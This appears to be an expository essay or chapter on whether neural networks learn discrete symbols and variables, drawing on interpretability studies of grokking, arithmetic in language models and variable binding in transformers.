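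Trained language models have both sharp and diffuse attention heads. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) gives examples from BERT, an early transformer. One head connects "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Wash., plant", across five intervening tokens. Another spreads its attention broadly and has no clear interpretation.

Sharp attention makes the choice of position discrete, but it also copies any error in the chosen vector. Later layers would have to remove that error. A language model that writes out its intermediate results does this automatically, because it picks one token at each step and reads that token's exact embedding at the next.

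### Attractors and evidence from the brain

The chain of relays sent its signal forward, but a network's units can also feed back into one another. Such a network may settle into a stable pattern of activity, called an attractor, and return to it after small disturbances. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) explains that each attractor in a discrete attractor network draws in the states around it, so a noisy version of a memory settles into the clean one. Researchers often use these networks to model working memory and decision-making. In a continuous attractor network, the stable states form an unbroken surface, which lets the network change state quickly. The survey suggests that real neural circuits are probably somewhere between these two idealized types.

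*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) cites work from 1987 in which artificial networks with feedback developed attractors without engineers building them in by hand. They arose especially when the connection between two units had the same weight in both directions.

Dynamicists sometimes explain concepts as attractors, but this creates a difficulty for them because it makes concepts discrete. Eliasmith quotes the mathematician David Mumford's remark that a system can't fall partly into two attractors. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) describes a model of the brain that uses such discrete attractors. The model reads and writes groups of bound features like a symbolic computer, but consists entirely of coupled differential equations. Given one feature of a stored group, it settles into the attractor for the whole group, which retrieves the other features. If the set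 of features is unfamiliar, it forms a new attractor. Because the model is a simulation, it shows that such equations can support symbols, but not that the brain works this way.

Evidence from real brains is harder to interpret. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) proposes three criteria for a symbolic neural state:

- It is one of a set of categories, and not a point on a scale.
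- Its role doesn't depend on the scale or intensity of the input, or on which sense the input came through.
- It combines with other states according to a syntax, and can take several roles in the result.

For the first two, the paper appeals to sparse, invariant coding, in which only a few neurons respond to a concept, whatever form it appears in, and cites a 2015 study by Valdez and colleagues. For the third, it cites a 2026 brain-imaging study by Si, Yang and colleagues, which located compositional operations in a circuit of frontal and parietal regions, mainly on the right side.

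These findings are better evidence for abstract codes than for discrete ones. A neuron could respond to the same person in every photograph and still fire faster for some photographs than for others. Brain imaging of this kind combines the activity of many neurons, so it can show where an operation happens but not whether the states involved are discrete. Graded activity is useful in some circuits. In the leech study, the graded responses of a single type of neuron were enough to distinguish very small differences in where and how hard something had touched the skin. But in simulations, Webb and colleagues found that graded firing rates made an attractor network noisier than all-or-none rates did.

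The reply from firing rates defeats premise 3 whether or not the brain is discrete. If people hold symbols in restored, nearly discrete states, networks can do so too. If people instead use graded states that are only approximately symbolic, as Smolensky thought, then variables don't require strict discreteness.

### Training a discrete function by small changes

A network that can represent discrete states may still be unable to learn them by gradient descent. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when its input exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Raising the input from 0.3 to 0.31 changes neither the output nor the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the unit's weights unchanged. The same is true at every input except the threshold, where the gradient is undefined.

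Training therefore needs a smooth approximation of the step. The curve sigmoid(10(x − 0.5)) has a slope of about 1 at 0.3, which is large enough to learn from. Replacing the 10 with 100 brings the curve much closer to a step, but reduces its slope at 0.3 to about 0.0000002. A unit can become almost discrete during training, but further training can then barely change it. Another method, the straight-through estimator, uses the real step when the network runs but treats its slope as 1 during backpropagation. The resulting gradient is an estimate, and its errors can compound if a network uses the method in many layers.

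Wright (2023), in *∂B Nets*, designed networks that train as smooth functions and then convert exactly into Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. During training, each signal and weight is a "soft bit" between 0 and 1. Hardening then turns each soft bit above 0.5 into true and the rest into false. Wright requires that hardening the inputs and then applying the Boolean function give the same answer as applying the smooth function and then hardening its output.

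Ordinary multiplication fails this test as a stand-in for "and". The inputs 0.6 and 0.6 both harden to true, but their product is 0.36, which hardens to false. Taking the smaller of the two inputs passes the test, but small changes to the larger input then have no effect, so it receives no gradient. Wright's solution starts from the smaller input and uses the average of both to adjust the result without letting it cross 0.5. When both inputs are high, the formula is

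0.5 + ½(x + y)(min(x, y) − 0.5)

For 0.6 and 0.9 this gives 0.575, which hardens to true. Raising the 0.9 to 1 increases the result to 0.58, so training receives a signal from both inputs.

A weight can also control whether an input is reversed, using the formula 1 − w + x(2w − 1). With x at 0.9, a weight of 0.2 gives 0.26, so true becomes false. A weight of 0.8 gives 0.74, so true stays true. As gradient descent moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 in small steps, the Boolean function it represents changes abruptly from "not x" to "x".

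Wright uses the straight-through estimator only in the last layer, where it makes the loss depend on the hardened answers. In preliminary experiments, these networks performed about as well as existing methods on standard machine learning problems, and hardening them lost no accuracy. This shows that gradient descent can produce a discrete function. But Wright chose components that would harden exactly, so we can infer little from the result about what training does in a network without them.

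Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied multilayer perceptrons, mostly with one internal layer, trained on Boolean formulas. Earlier theoretical work, including their own, had shown how to compute many Boolean expressions at once using shared neurons. They asked whether training would produce something similar.

In this scheme, called feature channel coding, each expression has a code, which is a set of neurons that all compute it. The code for "x3 and x6" might be neurons 4 and 10, each computing max(0, x3 + x6 − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Codes can overlap. Suppose neuron 4 also helps compute "x2 and x4". If x2 and x3 are the only true inputs, neuron 4 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and becomes active, although neither expression is true. Neuron 10 stays at 0, so the next layer can avoid a false positive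 by requiring both neurons to be active.

Adler and colleagues found such codes in the trained weights far more often than expected by chance, and saw them form gradually from random starting values. The trained networks used a softer version of the logic, subtracting a learned number instead of exactly 1. As the formulas grew, accuracy broke down because the networks ran out of room for the codes, and they seemed to have no other method.

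This is better evidence about gradient descent than the ∂B nets provide, because the architecture had no logical parts built in. But the networks were small, and the tasks they were trained on were themselves Boolean formulas. Neither study shows a general variable. "x3 and x6" always refers to the third and sixth inputs, and the network has no slot that it can fill with a new value and use elsewhere.

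### A counter that is almost symbolic

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for such a slot in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks received a series of demonstration tokens, then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. The numbers ran from 1 to 20, but training left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. No token stood for a number, so quantities appeared in the training data only as counts of tokens.

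They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a single vector, the hidden state. A programmer might solve the task with a variable, Count, that goes up by one at each demonstration token and down by one at each response token. The sequence would end when Count returned to zero. A second variable, Phase, would record whether the trigger had appeared. Another program could count the two kinds of token separately and stop when the totals matched.

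Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to swap Count between sequences, and treated a swap as successful only if the network then produced exactly the predicted number of tokens. Swaps worked better for a single Count than for two separate totals. In one network, two individual neurons closely tracked the count, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only about 40 per cent of the time. The value was spread across many units, as in Smolensky's scheme.

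The Count was not perfectly discrete. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large, and when the old and new values were far apart. If the network had held each number as a separate, equally reliable symbol, the failures should not have depended on the values. People show similar effects of size and distance in many number tasks. Grant and colleagues suggest that practice may partly explain the unevenness in the network, since it passes through the small numbers every time it counts to a large one. The examples that trained the search method had the same bias towards small numbers, so some of the unevenness may come from the measurement rather than the network.

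Count meets the conditions for a variable well but not perfectly. It takes many values, the network raises and lowers it in the same way whatever its value, and changing it usually has the predicted effect. The numbers left out of training all lay between numbers that were included, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could count beyond 20.

Small changes in the task also affected the result. When the demonstration and response tokens were identical, the ordinary method no longer found a clean Count. A more flexible method, which could stretch the activation space as well as rotate it, made over 95 per cent of swaps succeed for both the single-counter program and the two-counter one. The researchers could therefore control the network's behaviour, but they couldn't tell which program it had learned.

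Two-layer transformers solved the same task without a running count. At each step they recomputed the answer from the earlier tokens, in effect adding 1 for each demonstration token and subtracting 1 for each response. When Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector at the latest position after the first layer, the transformer's answer stayed the same 96 per cent of the time. They also proved that a transformer that updates a running total inside its layers needs another attention layer for every update. A shallow transformer therefore can't maintain such a count over a long sequence, even though its activations are just as continuous as those of a recurrent network.

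### Near-discrete processing in language models

Boleda argues that large language models combine the symbolic and continuous approaches to language. Grammar is mostly discrete, since a verb is either singular or plural, whereas the difference between "fast" and "swift" is a matter of degree. A sigmoid unit can handle both because it responds by degrees when its input is near zero and acts almost like a switch when its input is far from zero. Boleda proposes that training on language favours using both kinds of behaviour.

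Boleda calls processing near-discrete when a small part of a network has a causal role, which researchers can interpret, in handling one piece of linguistic information. One of Boleda's examples comes from a translation network that predates the transformer. Bau and colleagues changed the activation of a single neuron, which changed the tense of a French translation from a committee that "supported" the authorities' efforts to one that "supports" them.

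This definition, which Boleda admits is fuzzy, concerns how localised the processing is. A single neuron could control tense and still vary by degrees. The codes that Adler and colleagues found were spread over several shared neurons but computed something close to Boolean logic. Evidence that one neuron or head has a specific function is therefore not by itself evidence that it has discrete states.

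Boleda has since become more doubtful. In the talk *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2026) pointed out that researchers usually start from a familiar grammatical category and search the model for it, which could amount to cherry-picking. A study that started from the models instead of a category found a near-discrete mechanism with a much less impressive purpose. In many models, a few dimensions that are extreme for almost every input push the output towards frequent words such as "the", and the other dimensions have to counteract this to produce rarer words. Unfinished work on how much of a model contributes to each prediction had also found little sign of near-symbolic processing. Boleda concluded, very tentatively, that there is no evidence that such processing is pervasive.

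The mechanism for frequent words is a heuristic, and it is at least as discrete as many of the grammatical examples. Whether a mechanism is discrete or continuous therefore doesn't determine whether it uses variables. A sceptic who gives up premise 3 can still hold that gradient descent rarely finds variables in networks trained on ordinary data. Answering that claim requires evidence about which methods trained networks use.

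## Telling memorised answers, heuristics and algorithms apart

Arithmetic is useful for studying which methods networks use, because we can work out in advance how much each method would have to store. A network that memorises has to store one answer for every input. That means 10,000 answers for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 and a million for two numbers from 0 to 999, so one more digit multiplies the number of answers by 100. The column method taught at school needs only 200 stored facts, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. The same 200 facts will add numbers of any length, though longer numbers take more steps.

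Heuristics fall between memorised answers and algorithms. One heuristic might detect that a sum is between 90 and 99 and favour those ten answers, whichever two numbers are being added. It applies to hundreds of inputs, but it can't identify the exact answer by itself and doesn't help with other sums. Twenty such rules cover all sums of two numbers below 100, and numbers below 1,000 need 200. The number of rules grows with the range of the numbers, but more slowly than the number of possible pairs.

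We can tell the three apart by how many inputs a single mechanism covers and how much more the network must store as the number of cases grows. An algorithm here is one procedure that covers every input in its domain. The column method includes a small lookup table of digit facts, so finding a table inside a network doesn't show that the network memorised the task.

### Modular addition and grokking

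The best evidence that training can produce an algorithm comes from modular addition, which is addition on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 is 2 o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a circle of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each number was a single token, so the network had no digits to work with and no indication that 55 comes after 54.

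The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method from the weights. Let p be the size of the circle, and let the frequency k be a whole number that sets how fast the numbers go round it.

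1. The embeddings turn a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and do the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the multilayer perceptron multiply and add these to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p. They use the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. The score of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

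A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore greatest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p, so the network needs no separate step for the wrap-around.

Take p = 7 and k = 1, so that each step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees, and add 5 and 4. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2 on the circle, which is right, since 9 is 2 more than 7. The scores are:

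| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. On a circle of 113 numbers, the gap at k = 1 is less than 0.002, so the extra frequencies matter much more there. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

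The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

The delay before generalisation is related to weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that pulls every weight slightly towards zero throughout training. To track the two methods separately, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the network's scores at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 passes the loss fell even with the frequencies deleted, so the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, deleting them harmed performance on the training pairs more and more, so the circuit for rotation was growing alongside the memorised answers,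 although performance on unseen pairs had barely changed. Over the next few thousand passes the network lost the memorised answers, its weights shrank sharply, and it began to get the unseen pairs right. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general method until they are removed.

Both methods fit the training pairs, so the ordinary loss hardly distinguishes them. But weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours one circuit that serves every pair over thousands of stored answers, which need larger weights in total. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of circuits matter to the loss on this task, one that memorises and one that generalises. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and weaker weight decay delayed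 grokking. With enough training data, the loss on seen and unseen pairs fell together, without a delay.

This is a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent yields only memorised answers and heuristics, at least when it is combined with weight decay. The counterexample is limited, however, because the test used new pairs of numbers that had each appeared in dozens of training pairs. The network had to learn a position on its circles for each of the 113 numbers separately. It replaced a table of 12,769 answers with a table of 113 positions and one operation on them, so the table grows with p instead of p². The operation works for every pair of the 113 numbers, but it gives no way to place a 114th number or to switch to a circle of a different size.

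Training does not always lead to the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms. One-layer perceptrons used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the circle, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. But circular representations do appear in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image-generating network that grokked modular addition from pictures of numbers.

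An algorithm can easily look messier than it is when researchers analyse it using the wrong frequencies. Networks grok modular multiplication too, but earlier analyses found activity spread over all frequencies, which suggested a method much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of frequencies that suit addition but not multiplication. With frequencies suited to multiplication, the embeddings again involve only a few of them, and the network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

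On the circle of 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. The powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. Exponents wrap round at 6, so 7 is the same as 1, and the answer is 3¹, which is 3. Multiplying directly also gives 3, since 24 is 3 more than 21. A network using this method would look disorderly to anyone who arranged the numbers in their usual order.

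### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text alongside everything else, with no task-specific penalty pushing them towards a compact solution. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, none of which had received special training in arithmetic. The researchers used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number and the answer were single tokens, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

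They used interchange interventions, with source prompts such as "21 + 17 =", to find the components that mattered. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the multilayer perceptrons in the second half of the model then produced the answer. These parts alone scored 0.96 for how strongly they favoured the right answer, on a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged out scores 0.

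About 200 units per layer in those perceptrons, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each unit's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and saw recognisable patterns. One unit in Llama3-8B was active in subtractions whose result fell between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Other units responded when one of the numbers fell in a certain range, or when both were odd. An automatic procedure matched a unit to such a rule if the prompts that most activated the unit overlapped sufficiently with the prompts the rule predicted. It classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operator as heuristics.

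Suppose three such rules apply to 226 − 68. The first adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, the second to every answer from 140 to 165, and the third to every answer ending in 8. Only 158 gets three points. No rule subtracts 68 from 226, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use it instead of a robust algorithm or memorised answers. These heuristics were also the main source of correct answers early in training, so they had not replaced an earlier method.

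Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with Llama 3.1-8B, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each number's representation combines a position along a line with positions on four circles, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalised helix. Adding 36 and 59 then amounts to moving along the line and turning each circle:

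| Number | Line | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 59 | 59 | 59 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the two helices to the end of the prompt. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this a version of the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found.

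To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with one number changed, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, close to the 8.34 points from inserting the full activation vector. Inserting a general-purpose summary of the activations with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13 points. The model didn't use a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the helix is probably only part of how these models represent numbers.

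Researchers at Anthropic reported a further example in 2025, from the larger model Claude 3.5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) summarises how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another computes that it ends in 5, and a third that its last two digits are 95. The paths run in parallel, and together they favour the answer 95.

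### Whether the mixture is an algorithm

Even without the third path, combining a rough size with a last digit can be an exact method. Taking the number nearest to the estimate that has the right last digit always works if the estimate is off by less than 5. For example, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95, so we would expect a network that used this method to make errors of exactly ten.

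The method's generality depends on how the network estimates the size of the sum. If it uses rules for particular ranges, it needs more rules as the numbers get bigger. For six-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of the sum, which can be almost two million. The column method avoids this problem because it works on one column of digits at a time. Estimating the sum and working out its last digit is therefore an algorithm for small numbers, but one that may need more parts as the numbers grow.

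The two accounts of GPT-J are also more compatible than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the line in the helix, and a unit that responds to even results could be reading the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the quantities that the activations carry, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the units that compute with those quantities. A single unit from the modular addition network would also look like a heuristic, since it responds strongly to some pairs and weakly to others in a repeating pattern. We call that network's method an algorithm because one formula predicts what nearly all the units do together, for every pair.

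No one has shown this for language models over a comparable domain. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums right and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent, whereas Llama 3.1-8B got 98 per cent. An imprecise implementation of an exact method could produce such errors, but so could rules that leave gaps, and both teams ran their interventions only on prompts the models got right. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100. The mixture is therefore an algorithm at one level of description and a bag of heuristics at another. It matters for the sceptic's argument that no one has shown the mixture to work beyond the numbers the model has learned to represent.

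Beckmann and Queloz think such combinations are typical and describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: forming a concept that unites different descriptions of a thing, tracking facts about the current state of the world, and grasping a principle that unites many facts. They count the modular addition circuit as an example of the third kind. But they argue that the simpler mechanisms keep running alongside the better ones.

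The network trained on Othello moves is one of their examples. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record. But it also had local rules, such as one that updates certain squares when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. It relied less on the record of the board towards the end of the game, when simpler rules may have been enough.

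Beckmann and Queloz also cite an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that matter a great deal to only a few inputs and kept those that matter a little to very many. This suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but left logical reasoning largely intact. We would expect this result if memorised answers and shared procedures coexist in one network and depend on partly different weights.

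### Learning the leading digit first

These studies mostly examined networks after training, but in *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tracked how the method developed during training. They trained small transformers, with about 10 million weights, to add four numbers from 0 to 999, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The networks read and wrote one digit at a time. A person would work out the units first, because the carry passes from right to left, but the networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last.

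Zhao and colleagues then trained networks to write the answer backwards, with 1740 as 0471, so that the units digit came first and each carry would be available when needed. The networks still learned the thousands digit first, and they learned more slowly overall.

Zhao and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The first digit of an input gives some information about the first digit of the answer, since sums that contain a number in the 900s average about 2,450, while sums that contain a number below 100 average about 1,550. The last digit of an input, taken alone, gives no information about the last digit of the answer. If one number ends in 9 and the other three can end in anything, all ten final digits are equally likely. Early in training, then, a single input digit helps predict only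 the leading digit of the answer.

Knowing the carry out of a column changes this. If two digits add without a carry, the answer's digit can't be smaller than either of them, so each one narrows down what it can be. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in their task, each input digit carries information about the answer's digit in the same place once we know the carry out of that place. They suggest that a network that can predict the higher digits has partly computed the carries, which gives it something to learn from in the next place down. Training loss dropped at the same times as the matching rises in mutual information between the inputs and the network's predictions.

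They tested the idea by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. If the network could learn the places separately, or from right to left, the random digit should have done little harm to the other digits. But the lower digits stayed close to chance after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Random labels might have disrupted training in some other way, so they also trained with the correct answers, written backwards, and excluded the thousands digit from the loss. The three lower digits again had error rates near 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

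This is strong evidence that correlations in the data determined the order of learning. The order alone is weaker evidence about the final method, because a network can change methods during training. The modular addition network began by memorising and ended with an algorithm, and a network that starts with a rough estimate might refine it into an exact procedure. Working from the largest digit down is also a sensible way to reduce error quickly, although schools teach the reverse.

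Sorting provides better evidence of lasting trouble. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to put four numbers in order, and the networks learned to compare lengths early and then the separate digits all at once. They sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the input, such as one with the first three digits of one number and the last digit of another. A procedure that moved whole numbers would not make this error. It was more common when the digits gave conflicting cues, as in 6589 and 6682, where the first number has the smaller hundreds digit but the larger units digit. Such lists produced these errors 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for lists with numbers like 6582 and 6689, where both cues agree.

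Larger networks, with up to 100 million weights, learned addition in the same order. So did Pythia-1B, a language model that Zhao and colleagues trained further on addition. Writing out the sums for each column before the answer changed how learning progressed, but it still didn't follow the order taught in school.

They also tested ten open language models on 50 word problems about totals, adding between one and six extra clauses, such as another group of customers who each buy some DVDs. All ten, including those trained specifically for mathematics, became less accurate with more clauses, and they often left out a term or counted it twice. These mistakes resemble the sorting errors, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. They did not look inside any of the models, and a person with a sound method would also make more mistakes in a longer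 sum.

### The heuristics hypothesis

Some people think heuristics explain much more than how networks do arithmetic. The essay *The Heuristics Hypothesis* defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from the training data. It claims that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes, including any search or planning. On this view, a network generalises when it combines heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. It also claims, with less confidence, that learning many heuristics and how to combine them is enough to reach general intelligence and go beyond it.

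The essay acknowledges its main weakness, which is that we can break any computation down into heuristics if the bag can be any size. Its definition allows any arithmetic or logical operation and any lookup, so the column method and the rotation circuit for modular addition would both count as heuristics. The definition omits the sceptic's condition that a heuristic covers less than the whole task. The essay replies by pointing to its claim that people will be able to understand the pieces, which could turn out to be false. It also warns that researchers can find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so we should expect more evidence for simple rules whether or not they account for most of the computation.

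The hypothesis becomes testable once we restrict the rules. Suppose that each rule can depend on only one of the two numbers, and that the network adds up the votes for "even" and "odd". Such a network cannot compute whether a + b is even. "Even" would have to win when both numbers are even and when both are odd, and lose in the two mixed cases. But the two matching cases together contain exactly the same votes as the two mixed cases, so "even" can't win both of the first pair and lose both of the second. A network that does this task correctly must therefore combine the two numbers before it adds up the votes. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing rules that depend on both numbers, but they still require a limited set of patterns whose effects add up in no particular order. That version could also turn out to be false, for instance if a model kept adding correctly far beyond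 the ranges its rules cover.

A related view describes a language model as something like a huge lookup table whose entries are shallow circuits. The circuits share units, like the overlapping codes that Adler and colleagues found, so a network could hold many more of them than if each circuit had its own units. Each circuit is shallow because the network has a fixed number of layers in which to choose the next token. A fast, parallel process selects which circuits to use. This would explain why models often seem to try one strategy after another on a hard problem, and less often use the details of what went wrong to build a new strategy.

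Critics of this view think it overestimates how many circuits would fit. Sharing units makes room for the circuits' outputs, but the circuits must also share the weights that compute those outputs. A more basic objection is that shallow circuits can combine into a deep computation. A single logical operation is about as shallow as a circuit can be, yet enough of them wired together can carry out any computation on inputs of a given size. As a language model generates tokens, it can also attend at each new position to its own earlier internal states, so one shallow circuit's output can become another's input. And a shallow circuit can be fully general over its domain, as the one-layer modular addition network was.

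Another objection is that people rely on heuristics too. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but argue that people can notice when a shortcut is misleading them and override it, and that they look for a few principles to replace many separate rules. Weight decay had a similar effect on the modular addition network, though only during training. They write that a language model can contain a sound mechanism that doesn't determine its output. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. A model is then less likely to accept the valid argument that all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, and so some apples are institutions, than a valid argument about apples and fruit. People make the same kind of mistake, as Griffiths and colleagues noted, so the difference Beckmann and Queloz have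 in mind must be how often people catch it.

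## Variable binding found inside trained transformers

A model given "x = 7, y = x" has to work out what y stands for from that text, since y may have another value in the next one. It doesn't have to link values to names in a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", where it can use the numbers directly. Wu and colleagues trained a network from random weights on problems that require such links, to see whether and how it would learn to make them.

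Their transformer had 37.8 million parameters and was trained on 450,000 programs, with 49,000 more kept for testing. The programs used the 26 letters as variables and the digits 0 to 9 as values. Each program ended with a query such as "#z:", which the network had to answer with the right digit. When the generator added a line, it assigned a digit 30 per cent of the time and an earlier variable otherwise. It was more likely to choose variables at the end of long chains, so that a chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. The finished dataset had equal numbers of queries that needed one, two, three and four assignments.

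For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12 per cent of the time, little better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the network had picked up two heuristics: give the digit on the first line, or give the digit on the second line if there is one. These often worked because long chains tend to start early in a program. The network got over 90 per cent of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65 per cent when it was on line 2.

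Much later in training, accuracy rose sharply again, to 99 per cent and eventually above 99.9 per cent, wherever the answer was and however long the chain. Six runs with different random starting weights all went through the same three phases.

### One program traced through the layers

One test program contained the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" among its distractors, and ended with "#z:". To follow the 8 through the network, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions at one layer and one position at a time, with the same program but a different digit as the source. Wherever a swap changed the answer to the new digit, the value must have been passing through. The value took this route:

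1. It starts at its own position, on the right of "b = 8".
2. Two heads, one in layer 6 and a less important one in layer 7, copy it to the b in "q = b".
3. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 do most of the work of moving it on to the q in "z = q" and then to the z in the query.
4. Three heads in layer 11 move it from the query to the colon, where the network gives its answer.

This is close to the lookup design we built by hand at the start. The network also used one of the same heads, in layer 8, for two steps of the chain, which suggests the value has a similar form at each step.

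In the lookup design, the position on the right of an equals sign also had to carry the name of the variable on the left. Wu and colleagues found something similar in the trained network, where 10 directions in the residual stream at these positions distinguished the digits and 26 others distinguished the variable names. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87 per cent of the time. The network therefore stores the value and the name separately enough for us to change one without changing the other.

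This is good evidence that all three conditions for a variable are met. The slot can hold any digit, the same heads move the digit whatever its value, and changing the digit usually changes the answer as predicted. Wu and colleagues also trained a network with 10 per cent of the variable-number combinations left out, and it did about as well on those combinations as a network trained on all of them.

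In programs with four assignments, however, swaps at single positions traced the value only as far as the second step, even though the network still answered correctly. The value may travel by several routes at once in these programs, in which case a swap on one route would not be enough to change the answer.

Chains longer than any in training are a harder test, and the network stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. But long chains may also have made the task easier by leaving fewer possible answers. If the test programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, so the network would have at most four digits to choose from.

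It's also unclear how the network manages 13 steps. With only 12 layers, it can't move a value one step per layer. Each position might first fetch what lies one step back in its chain, then two steps back, then four, then eight, which would cover 15 steps in four rounds. But the detailed tracing covered programs with at most four assignments, so it doesn't show whether the network does this.

### The heuristic that stayed

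In the modular addition network, the general method replaced the memorised answers, but Wu and colleagues' network kept one of its heuristics. When the answer to a longer chain is on line 1, the fully trained network still sends the digit to the colon in an early layer, without following the chain. The general mechanism developed on top of this heuristic and overrides it when the heuristic would give the wrong answer. The line-2 heuristic mostly faded as the general mechanism took over.

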